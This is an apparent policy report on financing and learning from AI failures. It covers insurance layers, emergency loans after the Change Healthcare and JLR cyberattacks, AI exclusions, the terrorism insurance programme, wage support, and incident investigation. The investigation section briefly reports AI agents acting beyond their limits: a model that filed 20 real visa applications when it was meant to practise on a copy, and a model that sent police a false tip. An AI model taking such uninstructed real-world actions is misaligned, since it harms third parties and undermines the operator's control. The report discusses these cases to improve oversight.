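Even a well-run recovery costs money that a city may not have. If one failed benefit system does $100 million of damage, an update that breaks the same system in forty cities does $4 billion, which is more than many software suppliers are worth. An economic buffer is money or credit that an organisation or government arranges in advance to absorb such losses, such as reserves, insurance, public guarantees and income support.

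### Who pays as losses grow

Buffers for large losses usually work in layers. Whoever suffers or causes the damage pays first, from its own reserves. Private insurance pays the next part, up to the policy's limit. An industry pool, in which companies agree to share losses too large for any one of them, can pay a further part. The state covers some or all of the rest. The table uses invented limits for the benefit system's supplier.

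| Layer | Share of the loss it covers | One city fails ($ million) | Forty cities fail ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's reserves | First $50 million | 50 | 50 |
| Private insurance | Next $200 million | 50 | 200 |
| Industry pool | Next $750 million | 0 | 750 |
| State | Everything above $1 billion | 0 | 3,000 |

Reserves and insurance are enough for one failure, but the state pays three-quarters of the cost of forty.

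American nuclear operators share the costs of large accidents through a pool. Each site carries about $500 million of private insurance. Operators pay into the pool only if an accident costs more than that, and each then owes up to roughly $158 million per reactor, which raises the total available to about $16 billion. This works because there are more than 90 reactors, so an accident at one leaves most operators able to pay. Only a handful of companies develop the leading AI models, so a similar pool for AI would have few contributors, and the accident might ruin the largest of them.

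Investors can also cover some of the losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high yield but use their money to cover losses if a specified disaster happens. The contract has to define that disaster, which is easier for a hurricane than for a kind of AI failure that hasn't happened yet.

### Cash in the first weeks

An organisation can go bankrupt while waiting for money it will eventually receive. Suppose a clinic spends $50,000 a week and has $150,000 in the bank. A cyberattack on its billing company stops all its income for ten weeks. The clinic runs out of cash after three weeks, even though its patients' insurers will later pay every bill. A loan of $350,000 would keep it open, but full compensation after six months would come too late.

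Many American clinics stopped receiving payments in February 2024, when criminals launched a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth that processes medical claims and payments. AI did not cause this disruption, but a clinic would need cash just as urgently if an AI failure had stopped its payments. UnitedHealth put its own costs from the attack at about $3.1 billion for 2024.

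Most of the emergency money came from UnitedHealth itself. By late March it had lent $3.3 billion, more than 40% of it to hospitals and health centres serving high-risk patients, according to Insurance Journal's *UnitedHealth Offers Over $3.3B in Loans to Providers Hit by Cyberattack* (2024). Becker's Hospital Review's *Providers repay $5.8B in Change Healthcare cyberattack loans* reports that the total later reached $9.03 billion. Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, set out its terms for early payments in CMS's *Change Healthcare/Optum Payment Disruption (CHOPD) Accelerated Payments to Part A Providers* (2024), dated 9 March, more than two weeks after the attack. By then the clinic in the example would have had only a few days of cash left.

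Medicare advanced $2.55 billion to more than 4,200 hospitals and similar providers, and $717 million to doctors and equipment suppliers. MDedge reports that each advance covered at most 30 days of a provider's usual claims, with repayment due within about 90 days, and that Medicare had recovered 96% by the time the programme ended. The advances were quick and cost taxpayers little, but they were of little use to children's clinics, which have hardly any Medicare claims to base an advance on. Small practices were badly short of cash. In an informal American Medical Association survey that spring, 55% of responding practices said they had used personal funds to cover expenses, though the worst-affected practices were probably the most likely to answer.

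The UnitedHealth loans led to a dispute over repayment. The company initially gave borrowers 45 business days to repay, although some of its systems took months to resume. Its chief executive told Congress that help would last until payments returned to normal. In 2025, Niasse and Satija reported for Reuters that the company was demanding full repayment and threatening to withhold what it owed providers for treating patients. HealthExec's *UnitedHealth garnishing claims to recoup ‘loans’ from Change Healthcare hack* describes a children's neurology practice in New Jersey that had money deducted from its bills. A health lawyer quoted in BenefitsPRO's *UnitedHealth pressures doctors for repayments* (2025) thought the loan agreements took advantage of desperate providers. Change Healthcare replied that it had meant the interest-free loans to cover a short-term gap.

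By mid-2025 providers had repaid UnitedHealth about $5.8 billion and still owed more than $3.2 billion. UnitedHealth was entitled to ask for repayment, but borrowers were in a weak position because their lender also owed them money and had caused the delay. It would be fairer to have an independent lender that begins collecting repayments only once a provider's income has recovered.

Britain took a different approach after a cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), which was not an AI failure either. The attack halted production for about five weeks from 1 September 2025 (Retail Systems, *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*). JLR's British plants normally make about 1,000 cars a day (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*). The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that classifies cyberattacks, estimated the cost to the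 British economy at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion). Computer Weekly reports that the attack harmed more than 5,000 other organisations. Analysts had put JLR's own losses at about £50 million a week, or £250 million over five weeks. The £1.9 billion estimate also includes the cost of rebuilding computer systems and the business that suppliers lost (Infosecurity Magazine, *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*).

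Almost four weeks into the shutdown, the government announced a guarantee that it expected to unlock up to £1.5 billion in lending to JLR (UK government, *Government backs Jaguar Land Rover with £1.5 billion loan guarantee*). A bank provides the money, and the state repays most of the loan if the company can't (teiss, *Cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover costs company £1.9 billion, says CMC*). If JLR repays, the guarantee costs taxpayers almost nothing.

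The guaranteed loan was meant to keep suppliers in business, but it went to JLR. National CIO Review's *UK’s Most Damaging Cyber Event Shuts Down JLR for Weeks* reports that JLR began paying vendors up front even before it used the guaranteed funds, so it did pass money on. However, a small firm that sold parts to another supplier still depended on that supplier to pay promptly. Early payment for old orders also doesn't replace new orders that never arrive. The trade union Unite wanted the state to pay part of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them. This support would have reached the small firms more directly.

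Both governments designed their support after the damage had begun. A city could instead agree on the terms beforehand. For instance, any landlord or care provider that relies on the city's benefit payments could receive 30 days of its usual income within 48 hours of a declared emergency, and start repaying once normal payments resume.

### Why AI losses are hard to insure

To set a premium, an insurer has to estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be. EconoFact points out that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents. Suppose 100 cities run similar benefit systems for a year without a serious failure. Even if the true annual failure rate were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures that year. If a failure would cost $100 million in each city, the fair annual premium for each city could be anywhere from almost nothing to $3 million. Last year's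 record also becomes less useful for predicting the next year's losses when the supplier installs a new model.

Losses from AI are also hard to insure because many policyholders can suffer them at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the failures are independent, it can expect about 10 claims a year, and the chance of more than 20 is much less than 1%, so reserves of $20 million are enough in almost every year. If all 1,000 customers use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the average annual cost is still $10 million, but each year there is a 1% chance that the insurer owes $1 billion. To cover those claims it would need fifty times the reserves, and its customers would have to pay for the larger reserves.

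It may also be unclear whether AI caused a loss, or which insurance policy should cover it. Fakti.bg's *Insurers argue over who will bear the risk of artificial intelligence*, which relays a Reuters report, describes disagreement at an industry conference in Philadelphia. One speaker thought AI mainly concerned the policies that protect company directors, while another thought cyber policies should clearly cover leaks of personal data through an AI tool. A claims manager from the insurer AXA XL said that after a break-in, investigators might never know whether the attackers had used AI.

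National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives the example of a patient who dies after a wrong diagnosis because an AI tool that takes notes for the doctor invented a crucial detail. Malpractice insurance should pay if the doctor read the note and missed the mistake, but if the note triggered a prescription without any human involvement, it is less certain that this counts as a professional error.

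Cyber insurance had many of the same problems and still has some of them. *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a comment the think tank FDD sent to the US Treasury, notes that the market has grown over two decades to more than $14 billion in premiums but has persistent gaps and volatile prices.

Parametric insurance pays a fixed sum when something measurable happens, such as an outage of more than 12 hours, which avoids arguments over what caused the loss. It can pay within days, so it is a good source of emergency cash, but the sum may be much more or less than the real loss. It would also not cover the benefit office's worst kind of failure, in which the system keeps running but makes wrong decisions.

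### What insurers offer in late 2026

Most insurance policies were written without AI in mind, so they neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses. Insurers call this "silent" cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times in October 2026.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes forms that many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. Of the two narrower forms, one excludes only harms such as defamation, and the other applies to products and completed work. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which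 covers any system trained on data that can create "content or responses" and could therefore include a lot of ordinary software. The insurer Berkley has a broader "absolute" exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI by anyone.

It is less clear how many customers have lost cover, because an insurer can file an exclusion form with a regulator without adding it to anyone's policy. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they write it in. She has an interest in the problem because her company wants to sell insurers the evidence to price AI.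 In July, a lawyer and one of the forms' authors told Insurance Journal that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would use the forms (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Large insurers such as AIG and Chubb have the option to use them, but AIG adopts these standard forms automatically.

In October, Marsh, the largest broker, which negotiates for policyholders, called exclusions a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere if an insurer imposed them.

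A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million, which is half the damage from one city's failure and just over 1% of the damage from forty such failures. The start-ups Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also want to provide cover, with support from Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Testudo's chief executive said that the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it. Some developers have considered setting aside investors' money instead. That money can pay for a lawsuit, but it may disappear in the same crisis that ruins the company.

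Small policies can still be useful, because insurers often test a model before covering it, and the developer may fix the model if it does badly. But a city should not treat its supplier's insurance as a recovery plan. At each renewal, it should ask for written confirmation that the policy covers losses from wrong AI decisions, including purely financial ones.

### The terrorism insurance programme as a model

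Terrorism insurance nearly disappeared in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers excluded terrorism from their policies, and building projects stalled because lenders would not finance them without that cover, as Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026) recounts. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in 2002, requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, though businesses don't have to buy it. The government pays part of the losses from a large attack.

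An insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums from the relevant kinds of insurance in the previous year. Above that, the government pays 80% and the insurer 20%. For an insurer with $5 billion in premiums and $3 billion in losses, the calculation is:

- Deductible: 20% of $5 billion = $1 billion
- Losses above the deductible: $3 billion − $1 billion = $2 billion
- Government's share: 80% of $2 billion = $1.6 billion
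- Insurer's total: $1 billion + 20% of $2 billion = $1.4 billion

Because insurers bear a share of the losses, they have a reason to charge riskier customers more, which limits moral hazard. Federal payments begin only when the industry's total losses exceed $200 million, and the programme does not cover insured losses above $100 billion a year.

Much of the government's money resembles a loan. If total losses stay below a threshold set by law, the Treasury must recover 140% of its payments by adding surcharges to later insurance premiums. In the example, policyholders across the country would repay up to $2.24 billion. The programme therefore provides cash when insurers need it most and spreads the cost over several years.

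The US federal terrorism insurance backstop, TRIA, runs until the end of 2027. The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 on 29 June 2026 to extend it to 2034, and its bill would raise the minimum loss for an event to count as terrorism from $5 million to $10 million starting in 2029, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026). The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 on 28 September. The bills differ, so the two chambers still had to agree on a final text, according to Hemenway's *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026).

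A short lapse in the law can do harm even if no attack happens. When the law lapsed in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed with regulators took effect automatically and removed cover without notice, according to the Office of Senator Crapo's *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*. The new AI exclusions could take effect the same way if a future AI programme needed regular renewal and lapsed.

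The terrorism programme does not cover AI accidents, such as a faulty software update, because it applies only to events that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism. A similar programme for AI would need a different trigger, such as losses above $500 million from one model or supplier. That trigger would again raise the problem of unclear causes, and the programme would have taxpayers support an industry whose biggest companies can afford to pay. Funding it through a fee on developers would be fairer than through a surcharge on every business.

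There is also no record of how quickly the programme pays, because the Treasury has never certified an attack. The programme has so far kept insurance available, but its ability to supply cash in the first weeks after a disaster is untested.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

The programme also includes a yearly exercise that may be easier to copy, in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate what they would have to pay. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes doing the same for AI catastrophes.

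In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers receive the coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings it hits. They estimate property damage, lost business and disability claims, then calculate how much they and the government would each pay. A contractor combines the answers so that the Treasury doesn't see individual companies' figures. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

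Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. Carpenter et al. cite an estimate that more than 700 companies took part in 2017, compared with 57 firms in a 2023 exercise at Lloyd's. The whole programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

The Treasury might ask what would happen if one AI model made wrong benefit decisions in forty cities for three weeks. The answers could show which losses no policy covers and help planners decide how large each layer of financing should be. The exercise seems well worth trying at this price.

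The exercise would probably not restrain exaggerated fears, although Carpenter and colleagues expect it to because underwriters would give less weight to implausible disasters. The Treasury chooses the scenario and insurers estimate the damage if it happens, so the exercise provides the size of the loss (L in the expected-loss formula) but not its probability (p). Even an absurd scenario would produce a precise figure. Insurers also count only insured losses, and many of the people an AI failure harms, such as benefit claimants, have no insurance against it. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, which would make its losses much harder to estimate than those of a plane crash.

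### Replacing lost wages

Governments have several ways to replace the income of people who lose work for a few weeks, as staff at JLR's suppliers did, or permanently because AI has taken over their jobs.

Unemployment insurance pays part of a worker's former wage for a limited time. If 500,000 people who earned £700 a week each receive half of it for 26 weeks, the cost is:

500,000 × £350 × 26 = £4.55 billion

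This is much more generous than what Britain provides. A worker who has paid enough contributions can get New Style Jobseeker's Allowance for up to 26 weeks, but it pays less than £100 a week, about a seventh of the wage in the example.

The evidence that unemployment insurance protects families is strong. Jonathan Gruber's *The Consumption Smoothing Benefits of Unemployment Insurance* (1997) estimated that American households cut their spending on food by about 7% after a job loss and would have cut it by 22% without the insurance. The protection lasts only about as long as the payments. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel's *Consumer Spending during Unemployment* (2019) used bank records and found that spending fell by about 12% when benefits ran out, even though recipients knew the date in advance.

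Under short-time work schemes, employers cut workers' hours instead of their jobs, and the state pays part of the lost wages. Pierre Cahuc and co-authors (*The Heterogeneous Impact of Short-Time Work*, 2021) found that France's scheme saved jobs during the 2008–09 recession at firms whose revenue had fallen sharply, but that other firms took the money for workers they would have kept anyway. In Italy, Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais (*Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions*, 2023) found that a similar scheme preserved jobs only until the subsidy ended. Short-time work is therefore well suited to a five-week factory shutdown but not to an occupation that AI has replaced.

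Retraining is meant to help people adapt to permanent changes in work, and its results are mixed. *What Works?* (2018), by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber, reviewed more than 200 studies of employment programmes and found average effects close to zero in the first year after completion, with larger gains after two or three years. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), by Lawrence Katz and co-authors, studied American courses that trained people for jobs local employers wanted to fill. Participants earned 14% to 39% more in the year after training. These programmes screened applicants carefully, so a scheme for everyone who loses a job would probably achieve less. Choosing what to teach is also hard, because AI may soon take over the new occupation as well.

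A broader income guarantee pays people whether or not they have lost a job. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), by Eva Vivalt and co-authors, reported an experiment in which 1,000 low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group received $50 a month. The group receiving $1,000 worked a little over an hour a week less than the comparison group. In 2017 and 2018, Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month. The recipients reported better wellbeing and worked slightly more than a comparison group, although other changes to benefit rules during the experiment make the employment result hard to interpret. Neither trial can show how permanent payments to a whole country would affect wages, prices or taxes. Paying £100 a week to 55 million British adults would cost £286 billion a year before any savings on other benefits.

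All of these payments need a working administration. If the failure has damaged the benefit system, the city has to send the extra money through its fallback.

### When the jobs do not return

Unemployment insurance and short-time work are designed for workers who will soon have a job again. If the job has gone for good, the payments end but the loss of income continues. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who had left struggling firms. Years later they still earned about 25% less than they would have otherwise. Public spending also continues after unemployment benefits end at 26 weeks. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in *The China Syndrome* (2013) that in the American regions most exposed to Chinese imports, government payments for disability, retirement and health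 care rose along with unemployment benefits.

Payroll taxes make the problem worse because their revenue falls when wages do. Suppose employers and workers together pay 20% of wages into the fund that finances unemployment benefits. Each lost £700 wage then costs the fund £350 in benefits and £140 in revenue.

| Duration | Benefits (£ billion) | Lost revenue (£ billion) | Total (£ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
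| 26 weeks | 4.55 | 1.82 | 6.37 |
| Three years, if benefits continue | 27.30 | 10.92 | 38.22 |

After a temporary shock, an unemployment insurance fund can borrow and repay the debt when people return to work. More than 30 American states borrowed after the 2008 financial crisis, and together they owed the federal government over $40 billion. If the jobs don't return, the payroll tax that repays the debt is collected on fewer wages. Raising that tax would also make people more expensive to employ compared with AI. A wider tax base that includes company profits would be a safer way to finance long-lasting support, although a country can't easily tax profits that an AI developer makes abroad.

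Support for people who permanently lose their jobs also needs to reward taking a new job at lower pay. Wage insurance does this by covering part of the difference between their old and new pay for a limited time, though it can't help someone who finds no job. An American programme for older workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years.

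People could also lose their jobs if AI earns too little to justify the investment in it. *After the AI Crash* (2026) warns that companies are investing trillions of dollars on the basis of tens of billions in revenue, and that a collapse could spread through the economy. It proposes larger unemployment benefits and a digital version of the Works Progress Administration, which gave millions of Americans public jobs during the Great Depression. Temporary support suits job losses from a crash better than those from automation, because demand for the same kinds of work can recover after a crash.

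### What AI has done to employment so far

To choose between temporary and lasting support, a government needs to know whether job losses will last, but studies of AI's early effects disagree. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) examined American payroll records. It found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline.

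Other evidence from 2025 shows little change overall. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked official records to surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects of more than about 1%. The Yale Budget Lab found no discernible disruption to the mix of American occupations in the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release.

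These findings can all be true, because a sharp fall among young people in a few occupations barely changes a national average. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's. The main dispute is over the cause of the American decline. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back. Both would have hurt young programmers even without AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared workers within the same firms and still found the gap, so these explanations probably don't account for all of it. The data in all three studies predate the more capable AI agents of 2026, so they are a weak guide to what happens next.

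*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum, found that American firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment mainly by hiring fewer people, not by dismissing more. If AI is responsible, unemployment insurance and short-time work would not help the young people it keeps from being hired, because they have no wage to insure, no hours to subsidise and usually no record of contributions. Support for them would have to come from training places, public jobs or payments that don't depend on past work.

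## Investigating, remembering and rehearsing

A city can repair its benefit system, compensate its claimants, cover its losses and still suffer the same failure five years later. If 15% of its staff leave each year, fewer than half of those who dealt with the first failure will still work there by then (0.85⁵ ≈ 44%). The city needs institutional memory, which is knowledge kept in records, rules and training so that it remains when staff leave.

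### From an event to a lasting change

Turning an event into lasting knowledge takes six steps. For each step, the table gives an example set in the benefit office and a real case in which the step failed or fell short.

| Step | In the benefit office | Where it has broken |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Save the logs and the model before the supplier replaces it | Dutch officials had no full record of parents' replies to their letters |
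| Investigate independently of blame | Ask someone outside the city and the supplier to find the causes | OpenAI limited the outside review of the Hugging Face intrusion to one week of events |
| Publish | Send the findings to the other 39 cities | Britain withheld the report on a 2016 pandemic exercise until 2020 |
| Assign an owner and a date | Name who will fix each weakness, and by when | Britain had completed only 8 of that exercise's 22 lessons by June 2020 |
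| Change rules and training | Require the new test before every update | American rules still don't require a cockpit aid that investigators first recommended in 2008 |
| Rehearse | Run the fallback on real claims every year | Hospital staff often lacked or ignored a procedure for record outages |

If each of the six steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 26% of lessons get through all six. Improving the weakest step helps most. Suppose five steps work 90% of the time, but at the remaining step only 30% of recommendations get an owner and a date. Then about 18% of lessons get through. Raising the weak step to 60% doubles that to 35%, while perfecting one of the others raises it only to 20%.

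A recommendation to "improve testing" has no owner, and nobody can tell when it is complete. The city could instead give its head of testing until 1 March to add 500 claims from households with irregular incomes to the trial set. The city's auditor would then check that staff used those claims to test the next update.

### How aviation learns from accidents

Aviation has the most developed version of these steps. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes and enforces the rules. The NTSB can't fine an airline or suspend a pilot, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Witnesses therefore have less reason to hide mistakes from it, though the FAA can still punish them.

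On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued urgent recommendations in March, and the transport secretary acted on them immediately. The NTSB finished its investigation about a year after the crash, and its final report contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026). An AI investigation could likewise issue urgent warnings within weeks and a full explanation later.

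Aviation also learns from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew descended too early, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it because pilots did not trust the FAA, which could punish them. Staff remove names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days.

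But investigators can't make anyone adopt their recommendations. The NTSB has recommended equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft since 2008, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026). Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, told senators that the 2025 collision would not have happened if their bill requiring this equipment had been law, according to Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026). The Senate had passed the bill unanimously, but it fell one vote short in the House of Representatives, whose leaders preferred their own version. Shepardson's *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (2026) reported that the standoff continued in July 2026, 18 years after the NTSB first recommended the equipment.

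### How much of this transfers to AI

An aircraft type flies for decades, so a lesson about its design can protect passengers for years. Developers replace AI models within months, so a year-long investigation may end after the model has left service. Findings about the model's behaviour will become outdated fastest. Flaws found in the systems around it, such as an access token with too many permissions or a backup that the agent could delete, should stay relevant for longer because the next model may work in the same systems.

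AI failures may also be hard to reproduce. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises a workshop that NIST held in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. They noted that an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions. An investigator may therefore have to replay an event many times. If a failure occurs in a share p of replays, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

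n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, an investigator needs about 300 replays to be confident of seeing it at least once, the same number as in the weekly check of claims. Testing a repair also takes about 300. Ten replays without a failure prove very little, but 300 make it unlikely that the failure still occurs in more than 1% of runs. The investigator can run these replays only with the original model, its instructions and a copy of the environment it worked in.

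Investigators can collect the wreckage of a crashed plane, but most of the evidence of an AI failure is on the computers of the developer and its suppliers. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two American security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. The practices include keeping model weights, tamper-resistant logs and records of actions that safeguards blocked, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies also want developers to check that the controls they strengthen after an incident would have caught it, for example by replaying the event.

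Victims also need to keep evidence, often for longer than they expect. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security company gives examples of slow discovery. An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip that went unnoticed for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. An organisation that deletes its logs after 90 days would have had nothing to examine in the Gemini case. The executive's company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the dates support keeping logs longer.

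Near-miss reporting should transfer well, because it doesn't depend on a particular model surviving. The American agencies define a "control near-miss" as an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For them, an incident requires significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department processed none of them, but the event revealed a weakness that could matter more elsewhere.

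The main obstacle is that a candid report can be used against whoever writes it. Hoefer points out that an account of what engineers knew, and when, would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Lawyers in National Law Review advise companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal protections against disclosure. That is sensible for a company, but it could keep the most useful findings from everyone else.

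Anonymity is a weaker protection in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, so a detailed report may identify its source even without a name. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) proposes a mandatory repository under federal oversight and a channel that removes identities. For the largest developers, a legal limit on using near-miss reports in court would probably encourage candour more than removing identities would. The limit should cover only the report, so that prosecutors could still use the original logs and victims could still sue.

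### What the incident databases count

Two public databases already record AI incidents. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it collects | Harms and near-harms from AI in use | Incidents (actual harm) and hazards (plausible future harm) |
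| Method | People submit reports; those about one event become one entry | Software scans the news; language models classify, summarise and group the results |
| Size in mid-November 2026 | Incident numbers up to 1828 | About 19,011 incidents and hazards |
| Recent growth | 148 new incident numbers, May to July 2026 | About 23 entries a day, mid-September to mid-November |

The OECD's total is about ten times larger mainly because the two projects count different things. On one day in November, the hazards in the OECD's monitor included a new Israeli missile and a German start-up that had raised $30 million for military drone software. The monitor also had two overlapping entries about suspected cheating with smart glasses in South Korean exams. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that filters about 1,000 AI-related news events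 a day, but gives both 10 and 30 as the number it keeps. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

The AI Incident Database is more selective. It relies mostly on news coverage, according to TIME, but recent entries also link to first-hand accounts, such as a Japanese city's notice about an autonomous bus that hit a wall. The database is growing faster. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new incident numbers for May to July 2026, compared with 108 for November 2025 to January 2026.

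Neither trend measures how often AI causes harm. TIME attributes part of the rise in the AI Incident Database to greater media attention. In the OECD's data, incidents are rising in number but stable as a share of all AI-related events, according to *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026). Dividing by news volume corrects for growing interest in AI, but not for what journalists choose to cover. Suppose there are 100 celebrity deepfakes and 100 wrongful benefit rejections, and the press covers 60 of the deepfakes and 5 of the rejections. A database built from the news would show twelve times as many deepfakes as rejections.

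The OECD's method has another drawback for anyone studying recovery. Its software adds articles to an entry for only four days after the event first appears, and it writes the summary when it creates the entry. Information about how long repairs took and whether victims were compensated usually emerges much later. The Federation of American Scientists considers both databases better suited to public accountability than to government use. They are good places to find cases worth investigating, but a city should not use either one to estimate the probability of failure for its plans.

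### Proposals for an investigation board

AI companies still largely investigate themselves, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. Two American bills would change that. One, which Senator Edward Markey proposed in September 2026, would create an independent board of five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board could demand evidence and would have to publish its findings, and the bill includes a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses.

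On 18 November two members of the House, a Republican and a Democrat, proposed a board inside the cybersecurity agency CISA to review major cyber incidents. The board could not enforce rules or assign liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that a majority of the board's members would have to approve each investigation.

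Markey's design is closer to the aviation model. A board inside CISA might have to investigate an incident in which CISA's own advice or response had failed. Congress faced the same problem with the NTSB, which began within the Department of Transportation and became fully independent in 1975. Both AI proposals also focus on cyber incidents, so they might not cover a case where a benefit system wrongly rejects thousands of claims but nobody has hacked it.

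Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and no government appears to have created a dedicated AI accident board. Some existing bodies can investigate part of the problem. The NTSB examined the 2018 crash in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the Dutch Safety Board investigated security flaws in Citrix software. Widening the powers of such a body could be faster than creating a new one. The body would still need more staff, and the NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* shows that its workforce fell from 445 in 2024 to 416 in September 2025.

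A board can also disappear. In 2022 the US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board, in which officials and company experts studied major cyberattacks. The government dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. A board that Congress establishes by law is harder to abolish.

### What organisations learn and forget

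The best-known evidence that organisations learn more from failure than from success comes from rocket launches. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied orbital launch attempts around the world from 1957 to 2004 and estimated how an organisation's earlier successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail. Failures improved later performance more than successes did, and the knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly. Organisations also learned more from large failures than from small ones.

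How quickly lessons fade can matter a great deal. An organisation that keeps 90% of a lesson each year loses half of it in about six and a half years, while one that keeps 70% loses half in about two years. These rates are invented, but they show why a city that has run its fallback without trouble for years may be less prepared than its record suggests.

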